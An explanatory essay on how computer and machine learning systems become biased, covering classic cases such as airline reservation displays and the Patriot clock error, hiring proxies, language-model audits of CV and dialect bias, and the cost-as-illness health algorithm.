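# How machine learning systems become biased, and why their past decisions are hard to explain

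## What makes a computer system biased rather than merely wrong?

Bias in a computer system is systematic and unfair discrimination against some people in favour of others. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave this definition in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), when most software followed rules that a programmer had written. Many systems that now judge people use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from records of past cases. Doctors, for example, consult predictive models when diagnosing patients, lenders when judging creditworthiness, and welfare agencies when choosing which families a social worker should visit (Fazelpour and Danks, *Algorithmic bias*, 2021).

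Bias in computer systems drew wide public attention about twenty years after Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote. Abeba Birhane, in her entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), attributes this to investigations of systems already in use, including a 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica on racial bias in a widely used American tool for predicting reoffending. Birhane also defines bias more broadly than Friedman and Nissenbaum did, to include "inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance" as well as injustice. Her definition suits public debate, but it obscures the difference between bias and error, which matters when someone has to fix a system. Many computer errors involve no bias, and a model can be biased even if it describes the world accurately.

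### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of £8,000. The bank records her income, her debts, her years in her present job, her missed payments and her postcode. These facts are the *features*. The bank wants to lend to good customers, but that aim is too vague for a computer, so someone at the bank replaces it with something measurable, such as whether a borrower repays in full within three years. This is the *target*, which the model has to predict.

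Choosing what a model should predict involves a value judgment. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that wants to predict "student success", which could mean grades, later salary or the respect of fellow students. Even the choice between first-year and second-year grades can matter. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model trained to predict first-year grades will put them at a disadvantage in admissions.

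The next step is *training*, in which a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that set how much each feature counts, until the predictions fit the outcomes of past loans as closely as possible. Developers hold back some of the records and test the finished model on them. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the same sequence for machine learning projects in general and warn that the people a model is used on may differ from the people in its training records, a difference usually called dataset shift. The bank's records are also incomplete, because they show which of the people it accepted repaid their loans but not whether the people it refused would have.

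The model gives each new application a *score*. The woman's score is 0.81, an estimated 81 per cent chance that she will repay. The bank refuses her because it lends only at 0.85 or above. This cut-off is the *threshold*, and data alone cannot determine it because it depends on how the bank weighs a bad debt against a lost customer. Ten months later the bank retrains the model on newer loans and lowers the threshold to 0.80. The same application would now score 0.87 and succeed. Each fixed state of a model, with its parameters, settings and threshold, is a *model version*, and the bank's complaints staff are looking at a different version from the one used to assess the woman's application.

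A single refusal shows little about how the bank treats groups, so analysts compare rates across groups. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the bank accepts. If "positive" means a prediction of default, the *false positive rate* is the share of people who would have repaid but whom the model marks as defaulters. *Calibration* means that scores match actual outcomes in every group, so about 81 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.81 repay.

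Suppose 100 people from one group apply to a bank for loans, and 80 of them would repay. The bank turns down 28 applicants, 16 of whom would have repaid. Its selection rate for the group is 72 per cent, and its false positive rate, the share of good payers it turns down, is 16 out of 80, or 20 per cent. If it turns down 32 of the 80 good payers in another group, that group's false positive rate is twice as high. In practice the bank has to estimate these figures, because the people it refuses never get the chance to repay. The harm an error does also depends on the setting. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, point out that when a system predicts reoffending, a false positive can put someone in prison wrongly, while a false negative leaves the public exposed to a dangerous person. Fazelpour and Danks note that when groups differ in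 how often they repay, a lender generally cannot equalise all such measures at once.

### Bias against which standard?

Statisticians use "bias" without implying blame. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) gives the example of a sample of people whose average height is 210 cm, drawn from a population whose average is 170 cm. The 40 cm difference is the bias of the estimate. Perhaps the researchers pinned the sign-up sheet too high on the noticeboard, but the bias did nobody an injustice.

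Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The same system can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the American figures they cite, women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population, but whether either deviation is morally wrong depends on how it came about and on what a fair distribution of jobs would look like. Danks and London also argue that a statistical bias is sometimes the right choice. For example, developers of a model for allocating health care might deliberately train it on data that differ from present reality, so that it does not perpetuate existing injustice.

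Two of Stinson's examples show how a harmless procedure can become harmful. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet waited longest. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson had also supervised a university exam where the last alphabetical group had its own hall, and all but one of the roughly 80 students there were Asian. The sorting was just as uneven as in the schools, but it did the students no harm because their hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

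### The 1996 definition and its test cases

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A system discriminates unfairly when it denies someone a good, or gives them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". In their imagined example, an automated credit advisor may reasonably mark down people who have repeatedly failed to pay their debts, but it is biased if it regularly marks down people with ethnic surnames. A correlation between surname and default in the bank's files would not by itself justify doing so. Danks and London treat this as a standard difficulty, because some facts about people carry statistical information that a decision-maker ought, morally or legally, not to use.

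Now suppose a random glitch makes the program occasionally refuse a creditworthy person. The refusal is unfair to that person, but Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count it as bias because it could happen to anyone.

Their example of an error that is systematic but not unfair comes from the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot defence battery on guard never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the Patriot's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into a form it could use for tracking. Its registers held only 24 bits, so each conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew with the count. After 8 hours of running, the clock was off by 0.0275 seconds, which shifted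 the area where the radar looked for its target by 55 metres. The Dhahran battery had been running for about 100 hours, so its clock was off by 0.34 seconds and the search area had shifted by 687 metres.

The fault was consistent and deadly, but it did not distinguish between groups of people. It depended on how long the system had been running and how fast the target was moving. If commanders had routinely left the batteries protecting one population's towns running longer than those protecting another's, the same arithmetic would have left the first population less protected, and there would have been reason to ask whether the system was biased.

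Stinson mentions blood oxygen monitors whose makers calibrated them for lighter skin. They are less accurate on dark skin and often miss dangerously low oxygen levels. Each bad reading is an ordinary measurement error, but the monitors are biased because people with dark skin get more of them. Suresh and Guttag ask what an image search for "CEO" should return when, as in 2018, women ran 5 per cent of the largest American companies. Results in that proportion would be accurate but could still reinforce a stereotype. So accuracy does not settle whether a system is biased. Neither does the designers' intention, because Friedman and Nissenbaum judge a system by its outcome.

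### Three sources, and the airlines

Friedman and Nissenbaum studied 17 computer systems and identified three sources of bias. *Preexisting bias* comes from individuals, institutions or society, and usually exists before anyone builds the system. *Technical bias* comes from technical limits or design choices, including turning a human judgment into a number. *Emergent bias* appears once the system is in use, because users, knowledge, values or circumstances differ from those the designers assumed.

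The airline reservation systems Sabre and Apollo are among their best-known cases. American Airlines owned Sabre, United Airlines owned Apollo, and both airlines placed terminals in travel agencies from the mid-1970s. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the business in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a case about government rules for such systems. Agencies with 43 per cent of the trade by revenue used Sabre, and agencies with 27 per cent used Apollo. The terminals also listed rival airlines, because agents had little use for a system that showed only one airline.

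The airlines that owned the reservation systems arranged the listings to favour their own flights. In the court's hypothetical example, a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to the Frontier flight, ranks it as if it left at 12:30, and lists United first. The screen still showed the true departure times, so an alert agent would not have been fooled. But it had room for only eight flights, and a few devices of this kind could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which an agent with an undemanding customer might never open. The court put the value of this seemingly small advantage at millions of dollars in extra passenger revenue.

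By the court's account, this is preexisting bias, because the owners wanted to sell their own seats and built that preference into the ranking. Friedman and Nissenbaum also use the case to illustrate technical bias. A small screen forces the system to present flights in batches, which makes their order decisive. Any ranking rule that consistently puts certain airlines on later screens will disadvantage them, whether or not anyone intended it.

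The case becomes one of emergent bias if one circumstance changes. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a reservation system for a group of airlines that all fly domestic routes. Its ranking rule places connections on a single airline ahead of connections that involve a change of airline. The rule doesn't consistently harm any of these airlines. Then foreign airlines join. They have no domestic flights to carry their passengers onward, so their connections nearly always involve a change of airline, and the rule moves them down the list even though nobody has changed the program. The category of bias depends on the rule's history and the setting in which it runs, so an inspector with only the code could not tell which of the three categories applied.

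### Are three categories enough?

Stinson regards the scheme as a good starting point but too coarse for present purposes, and calls technical bias "a hodge-podge of examples". Stinson tests the scheme on Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected jolts during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier districts have more smartphones, so they reported more potholes. Stinson finds it "hard to say" which kind of bias this is. It could be preexisting, because the inequality was there before the app; technical, because the app needs a certain kind of phone; or emergent, because the designers misjudged what their users had.

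The proposed remedy is to separate two questions that people tend to merge when they talk about "biased people" and "biased data": who, if anyone, is responsible, and which part of the system is biased. The bias may be in the selection of the problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, the building of the model, or its use. People can gather a faulty dataset without being careless, and honest programmers can build a biased model.

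Suresh and Guttag also divide bias into six kinds, according to where it occurs in a model's life cycle. The right-hand column below roughly matches these kinds with the three older categories.

| Life-cycle category | How it arises | Nearest older category |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The world itself is unjust, and accurate data reflect it | Preexisting |
| Representation | The training data contain too few cases of some kind | Technical; emergent if the population has changed since |
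| Measurement | Features or targets stand in badly for what matters | Technical; preexisting if they record prejudiced judgments |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups that need different ones | Technical |
| Evaluation | Test data or success measures do not suit the intended use | Technical |
| Deployment | People use or interpret the output inappropriately | Emergent |

The finer scheme handles Street Bump better. Suresh and Guttag give data from smartphone apps, which miss poorer and older people, as an example of representation bias. But the categories still overlap, and they acknowledge that one application may suffer from any combination of the six. Danks and London's list of five sources has the same problem, as their example of a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh shows. The training data are at fault if the car's makers meant it for the whole United States, but the fault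 lies in the use if they meant it for Pittsburgh and someone drives it elsewhere. The car itself is the same in both cases, as the airlines' ranking rule was.

Dobbe and colleagues keep the three categories, which divide bias by origin, but split the technical one into four parts: how developers measure things, which features and type of model they choose, what they use as the target, and which errors they try hardest to avoid. This repairs the category Stinson criticizes most. The three categories are still useful for explaining how a system came to be biased, provided that one case may belong to more than one of them.

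### What the source says about the remedy

Identifying the source of a bias helps people choose a repair. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often because it was trained on too few pictures of women. She collects many more, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely picks women. He also gathers many more records of women, but nothing changes because the ratings undervalue women, including those in the new records.

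The argument holds for those two engineers because each fault has a single source that they can correct. Often the source can't be corrected so easily. In the Toronto schools, the unevenness was in the data, but the boards could have corrected the data only by giving people new surnames. The sensible repairs were to hire teachers sooner or to stop handing out a scarce good by alphabet. Danks and London make the more general point that a bias in one part of a system can offset a bias in another. If developers cannot remove a known distortion from their training data, they may be able to build an opposite one into the processing. According to Fazelpour and Danks, much of the technical work on fairness takes a similar approach, in which researchers measure a disparity and adjust the data or the model until it shrinks, without diagnosing the cause. This can work, but it can also leave the cause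 in place. When an injustice lies deep in an institution, Fazelpour and Danks think the proper response is often to reform the institution.

Knowing the source of the bias did not settle the matter for the airlines either. US rules of November 1984 required unbiased displays and non-discriminatory booking fees, and the owners' extra revenue fell, according to a separate GAO report. United and American then set uniform fees for all airlines, raising them by as much as 264 per cent on Apollo and 600 per cent on Sabre. Disputes over the displays also continued. In the Federal Register (1997), the US Department of Transportation mentioned one about a change in how Apollo showed single-plane flights, which allegedly helped United. American eventually gave up its ownership of Sabre and later sued it for biasing displays, as Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* recounts.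 Even without the owners' original motive, a display still had to list some flight first.

### Why a decision may need explaining much later

Applying Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition requires evidence that a person rarely has on the day of the decision. The woman who scored 0.81 cannot tell from one letter whether the bank's refusals are systematic, because someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions to find out. She also cannot judge whether the grounds were reasonable until she knows what they were, and she may have no reason to ask until there is a later refusal, a newspaper report or a lawsuit. The government began investigating the airlines' terminals in 1982, when they had already been in travel agencies for several years.

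A system can also change before its failure is explained. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and the version that corrected the clock error reached Dhahran the day after the Scud struck. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders didn't use portable recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. GAO's staff began investigating in June 1991 and reported in February 1992. They could still explain the failure because it came from a fixed calculation that they could check in the program's instructions.

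The bank's model contains no such line to look up, because its decision on each applicant depends on parameters fitted to thousands of earlier loans. If the bank has retrained the model and discarded the old parameters, its staff can't answer her question about why she was turned down. They can explain only why the present version would give her 0.87 and accept her.

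## How do society's preconceptions get into a model?

A prejudice can enter a computer system in at least four ways. The people who commission or design the system may build in their own assumptions. Developers may train a model to predict past decisions that were unfair. Other facts in the data may indicate a characteristic, such as sex, that the developers have removed. Language models, which produce text and now also judge it, can learn prejudices from human writing and from people's ratings of the models' answers.

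### A rule copied faithfully

Assumptions can enter a program without any training data. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a client who writes racial prejudice into the specification for loan software. The bias can also be unintentional, as in their example of educational software that appeals more to boys than to girls because its makers share attitudes common in society.

Their example of bias that comes from an institution is the British Nationality Act program. Logic programmers at Imperial College London wrote it in the 1980s to find out whether a computer could work out the consequences of a statute. The British Nationality Act 1981 treated a woman as the mother of all her children, but a man as the father only of his legitimate ones. Suppose an unmarried couple had a baby in Britain, and one parent was British and the other a visiting foreign student. The baby was British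 if the mother was the British parent, but not if the father was. The program gave the same answers because the programmers had translated the Act correctly.

Friedman and Nissenbaum call the program biased against unmarried fathers and their children, and they trace the bias to the law. A version that treated both parents alike would have been fairer, but it would have wrongly told some families that their children were British. Only Parliament could remove the bias, and it changed the rule for children born from July 2006.

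### Past decisions as the target

A machine learning system can pick up an unfair rule from past decisions without anyone writing the rule down. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places in the 1980s. The school developed a program to sort applications, using admission files from the years when people had done the selecting. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the earlier selectors apparently had. The British Medical Journal commented that the program was not adding new bias but "merely reflecting that already in the system".

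An example shows why ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a company, and 50 in each group are suited to the work. All the suited applicants pass the interview and all the others fail it. In each group, 20 of the suited applicants get high marks, 20 get middling marks and 10 get low marks. The managers hire men with high or middling marks but hire women only if their marks are high, so they end up with 40 suited men and 20 suited women.

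The company now trains a model on these records to predict the managers' decisions. The model can reproduce every decision from each applicant's sex and mark. It recommends 40 men and 20 women from each similar batch of applicants, and its accuracy on records held back from training is 100 per cent. This test cannot expose the double standard, because its answers come from the same managers. The model is right about who can do the job for only 160 of the 200 applicants, because it rejects 10 suited men and 30 suited women.

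The new recruits' performance will not reveal the problem either, because everyone the model recommends can do the job. Like the bank, the company has no record of how the people it rejected would have performed.

### Taking sex out of the data

Deleting sex from the records, the obvious repair, can still leave information about it in other features. Suppose the records also show whether an applicant has ever taken a career break of more than a year. Among applicants with any given interview mark, 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men have taken one. The break has nothing to do with suitability, but it is a *proxy* for sex, meaning a recorded feature that carries information about something else.

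The proxy matters for applicants with middling marks, because the managers treated men and women in that band differently. Of those who have had no break, 16 are men and 4 are women. The managers hired all of the men and none of the women, so the model gives anyone in this group an 80 per cent chance of being hired. Of those who have had a break, 4 are men and 16 are women. The managers again hired only the men, so the model gives this group a 20 per cent chance. If the company accepts everyone with at least an even chance, the model now recommends 36 men and 24 women. Most of the gap remains, and 4 men lose their places because their career histories resemble those of most women.

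The table compares this model with three others.

| Information used | Target | Men recommended | Women recommended | Agreement with past hiring | Correct about suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and mark | Past hiring | 40 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Career break and mark | Past hiring | 36 | 24 | 96% | 80% |
| Mark only | Past hiring | 40 | 40 | 90% | 90% |
| Mark only | Suitability | 50 | 50 | 80% | 100% |

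The model that predicts everyone's suitability correctly scores worst on the company's own test, which measures agreement with past hiring. A developer who relied on that test would choose the career-break model over either of the models that treat men and women alike. The problem comes from training the model to predict past hiring decisions. If the company trained it to predict suitability instead, career breaks could stay in the data without doing harm, because in this example they would not improve the prediction. But real companies seldom have a record of suitability, and whatever they measure instead can introduce its own bias, as when a health system uses the cost of care as a measure of illness.

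In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club. Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral to the terms they had found, but they could not be sure that no other terms had the same effect.

Language models can infer ethnicity and sex from proxies without being trained on an employer's records. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The models they tested scored between 0.925 and 0.997 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity, and did nearly as well on sex. When 18 models compared each variant with a CV that left out the added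 details, the best-treated group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points above the worst-treated group's. Chinese men most often had the highest win rate, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to have the lowest. Asking the models to explain themselves first did not reliably narrow the gap.

A model may identify someone's background, however, without marking them down for it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every CV the same language entry and varied only the prose about interests and community work. Nine models still identified the intended background about three times in four. But when the models scored the candidates out of 100, the average difference between minority and Anglo-Australian candidates was below 0.13 points. A much larger gap appeared when Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two CVs and forbade ties, but it disappeared when they allowed ties.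 The models had mostly picked whichever CV came first. Tan and colleagues allowed ties and averaged over both orders, so a preference for the first CV does not explain their result.

### What people write and what they reward

A language model begins by learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Omissions from that collection can matter as much as its contents. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite work by Deas and colleagues showing that the automatic filters developers use to remove poor or offensive text discard a disproportionate amount of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The dialect makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training collections.

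Developers later ask people to rate a language model's answers. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' taste becomes a training target, much as the managers' decisions did at the imaginary company. Haq and Saldías also cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and were on average 4 per cent less accurate on it.

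*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that language models learn a preference for standard English in training. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested rated "I'm going to stay in my room" more likely to come next than "Imma stay in my room", though the second fits the speaker better. Across the whole test, all six favoured standard English. A model trained to predict text would favour the more common form even if nobody looked down on the other. The preference raises a question of fairness when someone uses the model to judge people who write in African American English.

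Developers also use the rating stage of training to discourage prejudice. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The researchers suspect that training meant to correct bias was responsible, but did not establish the cause.

### Same application, different name

To measure the effect of a name, researchers give a model applications that differ only in the name. Economists had used the same method on employers for years, and found that American employers called back applicants with distinctively Black names less often.

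Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large test of this kind on 14 language models. Each model received 24,024 pairs of applications for real American vacancies and decided whether to offer telephone interviews. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues read this as a reversal between generations of models, although their evidence about the older generation comes from a single model. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair.

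In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous CVs into versions for men and women of six ethnic groups and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Every model's average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Part of the gap came from wording, because the men's versions used adjectives such as "decisive" where the women's used ones such as "empathetic". A smaller test of four models kept the wording identical except for the name, title and pronoun. The male versions still received higher estimates from three of the models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one when they acted as a senior expert.

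Other researchers have found almost no difference in how models treat ethnic groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any ethnic difference they measured.

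That null result is limited because Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field and very short instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that longer and more realistic instructions could bring out a bias. When they added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and limits on how many candidates to accept, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer therefore has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and on the decision it wants made, rather than rely on a null result from someone else's test.

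### Same message, different dialect

The evidence on dialect is more consistent, and it fits the history of prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version of the same message. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

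Kondapally and colleagues measured each gap by dividing the average difference between the paired ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated each tweet on its own, they rated the standard English versions as more articulate, with gaps of 0.59 to 0.69, while the gaps on determination were below 0.2. When they rated the two versions side by side, most gaps widened, and the gaps for the model DeepSeek-V3 grew by about half on average. This widening matters for recruitment, where a system often has to compare candidates.

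Some of the difference may come from the translators, who may have softened the tone of the tweets when they rewrote them in standard English. That would affect ratings for rudeness or aggression, but it explains the ratings for intelligence less easily. No model was choosing whom to employ, so the figures do not show how many jobs people would lose because of such a bias.

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to mention race or dialect explicitly. According to Haq and Saldías, earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans favourably when a prompt named the group, but judged them harshly when only dialect indicated the group. This would fit training that taught models to be careful around certain words. Yet when Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialects in side-by-side comparisons, the gaps grew in two of their three models.

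### Is an accurate mirror biased?

A system can accurately mirror society and still be biased, contrary to one defence of such systems. The imaginary company's model is accurate about what the managers did, but the company uses it to find out who can do the job, and it is wrong about 30 women who were suited to it.

The nationality program is a harder case because it correctly determined what it was meant to determine. Friedman and Nissenbaum still call it biased, because accurately copying an unfair rule produces an unfair outcome. A badly chosen target can also produce unfair outcomes, even when the measurements are good. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, a company defines good employees as those who are rarely late. This puts people from immigrant backgrounds at a disadvantage if they are poorer on average and live further from work.

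But a system can also reflect an unequal world without being biased. In the United States, a computer program matches medical graduates with residencies, their first hospital posts. Graduates and hospitals rank each other, and the program pairs them based on those rankings. Rural hospitals regularly fare poorly in the match. Friedman and Nissenbaum accept some other complaints about it, but they don't consider it biased against rural hospitals, because the result reflects where graduates want to work.

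A mathematical result supports them. Economists call a matching *stable* if no graduate and hospital would both prefer each other to what they have been given. In *On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals* (1986), the economist Alvin Roth proved that a hospital left with empty posts in one stable matching gets exactly the same graduates in every other. Switching to another program that produced stable matchings would therefore not send such a hospital any more doctors. To fill the empty posts, someone would have to make them more attractive or overrule the graduates' preferences.

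The match is meant to serve the preferences of the graduates it places, and a graduate is entitled to prefer a city. The company, however, treats managers' choices as evidence of who is suited to the work, and for women they are poor evidence. A hospital has no right to a graduate who would rather be elsewhere, but a woman with a middling mark can fairly expect the same treatment as a man with that mark.

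This defence of the match depends on the reasons for the rankings. If hospitals ranked Black graduates lower because of their race, the program would follow that preference as exactly as it follows a graduate's wish to live in Boston, and the match would be biased.

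## How can technical choices produce bias that nobody intended?

A computer system can disadvantage people even when nobody was prejudiced against them. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a scheduler for the shared computers of the 1960s, on which many people at separate terminals used one processor. If a machine took jobs strictly in order of arrival, someone correcting a line of text could get stuck behind an hour-long calculation. To avoid this, Fernando Corbató of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a scheduler that ran every new command for a short burst. A command that needed longer went into a second queue, which the processor served only when no new commands were waiting. If the command still didn't finish in its next, longer burst, it dropped into a third queue, behind everything in the other two.

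The scheduler finished short jobs quickly, but a long one could in principle wait all day, so people who regularly ran long programs got consistently worse service. Friedman and Nissenbaum call this unfair, and compare it to a supermarket where customers with fewer than ten items may always go ahead of customers with more. The bias came from sharing out too little processing power. It was not preexisting, because nobody had set out to discourage long programs. Some users got around the rule by stopping their programs by hand and restarting them a moment later, so that the scheduler treated each piece as a new command.

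Whether running the shortest jobs first is unfair is debatable. Suppose ten one-minute jobs and one hour-long job arrive together. Running the short jobs first delays the long one by ten minutes, while running the long one first delays ten people by an hour each. Most users would probably accept that trade-off. This policy becomes hard to defend when new short jobs keep arriving and the long one never runs.

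### Four technical sources

Scarce processing power, like the airlines' small screen, is a limitation of the tools. Friedman and Nissenbaum name three other technical sources of bias: algorithms used out of context, faulty random number generation, and attempts to formalise human concepts.

The instruments that supply a model's data can bias it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that readings from blood oxygen monitors that misread dark skin go into electronic health records, and developers train models on those records. Such a model may learn that a patient with dangerously low oxygen was well. Doctors also order some blood tests unevenly across groups, which can bias models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*.

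Friedman and Nissenbaum's example of an algorithm used out of context is a program that queues aircraft for take-off and ranks those ready at about the same time alphabetically by airline. Alphabetical order is harmless in a telephone directory, but here it keeps the same airlines waiting every day. Something similar happens when developers fit a model to broad averages and doctors apply it to people who differ from those averages. SCORE2, a European model, estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Its developers divided Europe into four regions and adjusted the model to the average risk in each. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports that in the Netherlands it performed worse for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin. The developers had adjusted the model for the region where these people lived, so the fault lay in the design.

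Faulty random numbers could bias a program that allocates a scarce drug by lot, so that it favours people near the end of the database. Even a small mistake can bias the draw. Suppose a program has to pick one of four patients, numbered 0 to 3. It draws a random digit from 0 to 9, divides it by four and picks the patient whose number is the remainder. Three digits (0, 4 and 8) lead to patient 0 and three to patient 1, but only two lead to each of the others. Patients 0 and 1 therefore have a 30 per cent chance each, and patients 2 and 3 have 20 per cent. If patients are numbered in order of registration, newcomers have a lower chance in every draw. Machine learning has no close equivalent. Training uses random numbers, and two runs can produce equally accurate models that disagree about the same person, but chance usually determines who is worse off.

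Formalising a human concept, such as a judgment, means putting it into terms a computer can handle. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a legal program that advises defendants on plea bargains as if the law left no room for interpretation. In a milder example from Dobbe and colleagues, Netflix replaced ratings of one to five stars with "likes". This may have made rating a film easier, but the data no longer distinguished films people enjoyed from films they loved. Anyone who trains a predictive model makes this kind of choice when they choose its target.

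### When cost stood in for illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Unlike most outside researchers, the team had access to the software's inputs, target and scores, and to records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

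The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses can miss illness that no doctor has recorded, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also suggested that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

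The software did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a model that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate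 how ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These are shares of the selected group, not the proportion of Black patients who get help. The simulation relied on illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, data no model would have when making the prediction.

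Another experiment gives a better idea of what a different target could achieve in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data in the same way but with different targets. They then looked at the top 3 per cent of scores among patients held back from training.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
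|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy would have seen little sign of this, because all three models predicted every outcome reasonably well.

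The choice of features also matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to examine it. A feature can make a model better at predicting cost but worse at finding sick people. If patients who live far from a clinic see doctors less often, adding distance to the model will lower their predicted costs, and therefore their scores, even though they are no healthier.

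### What happened after the study

The developer was Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, according to a statement by Senator Ron Wyden (2024). Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

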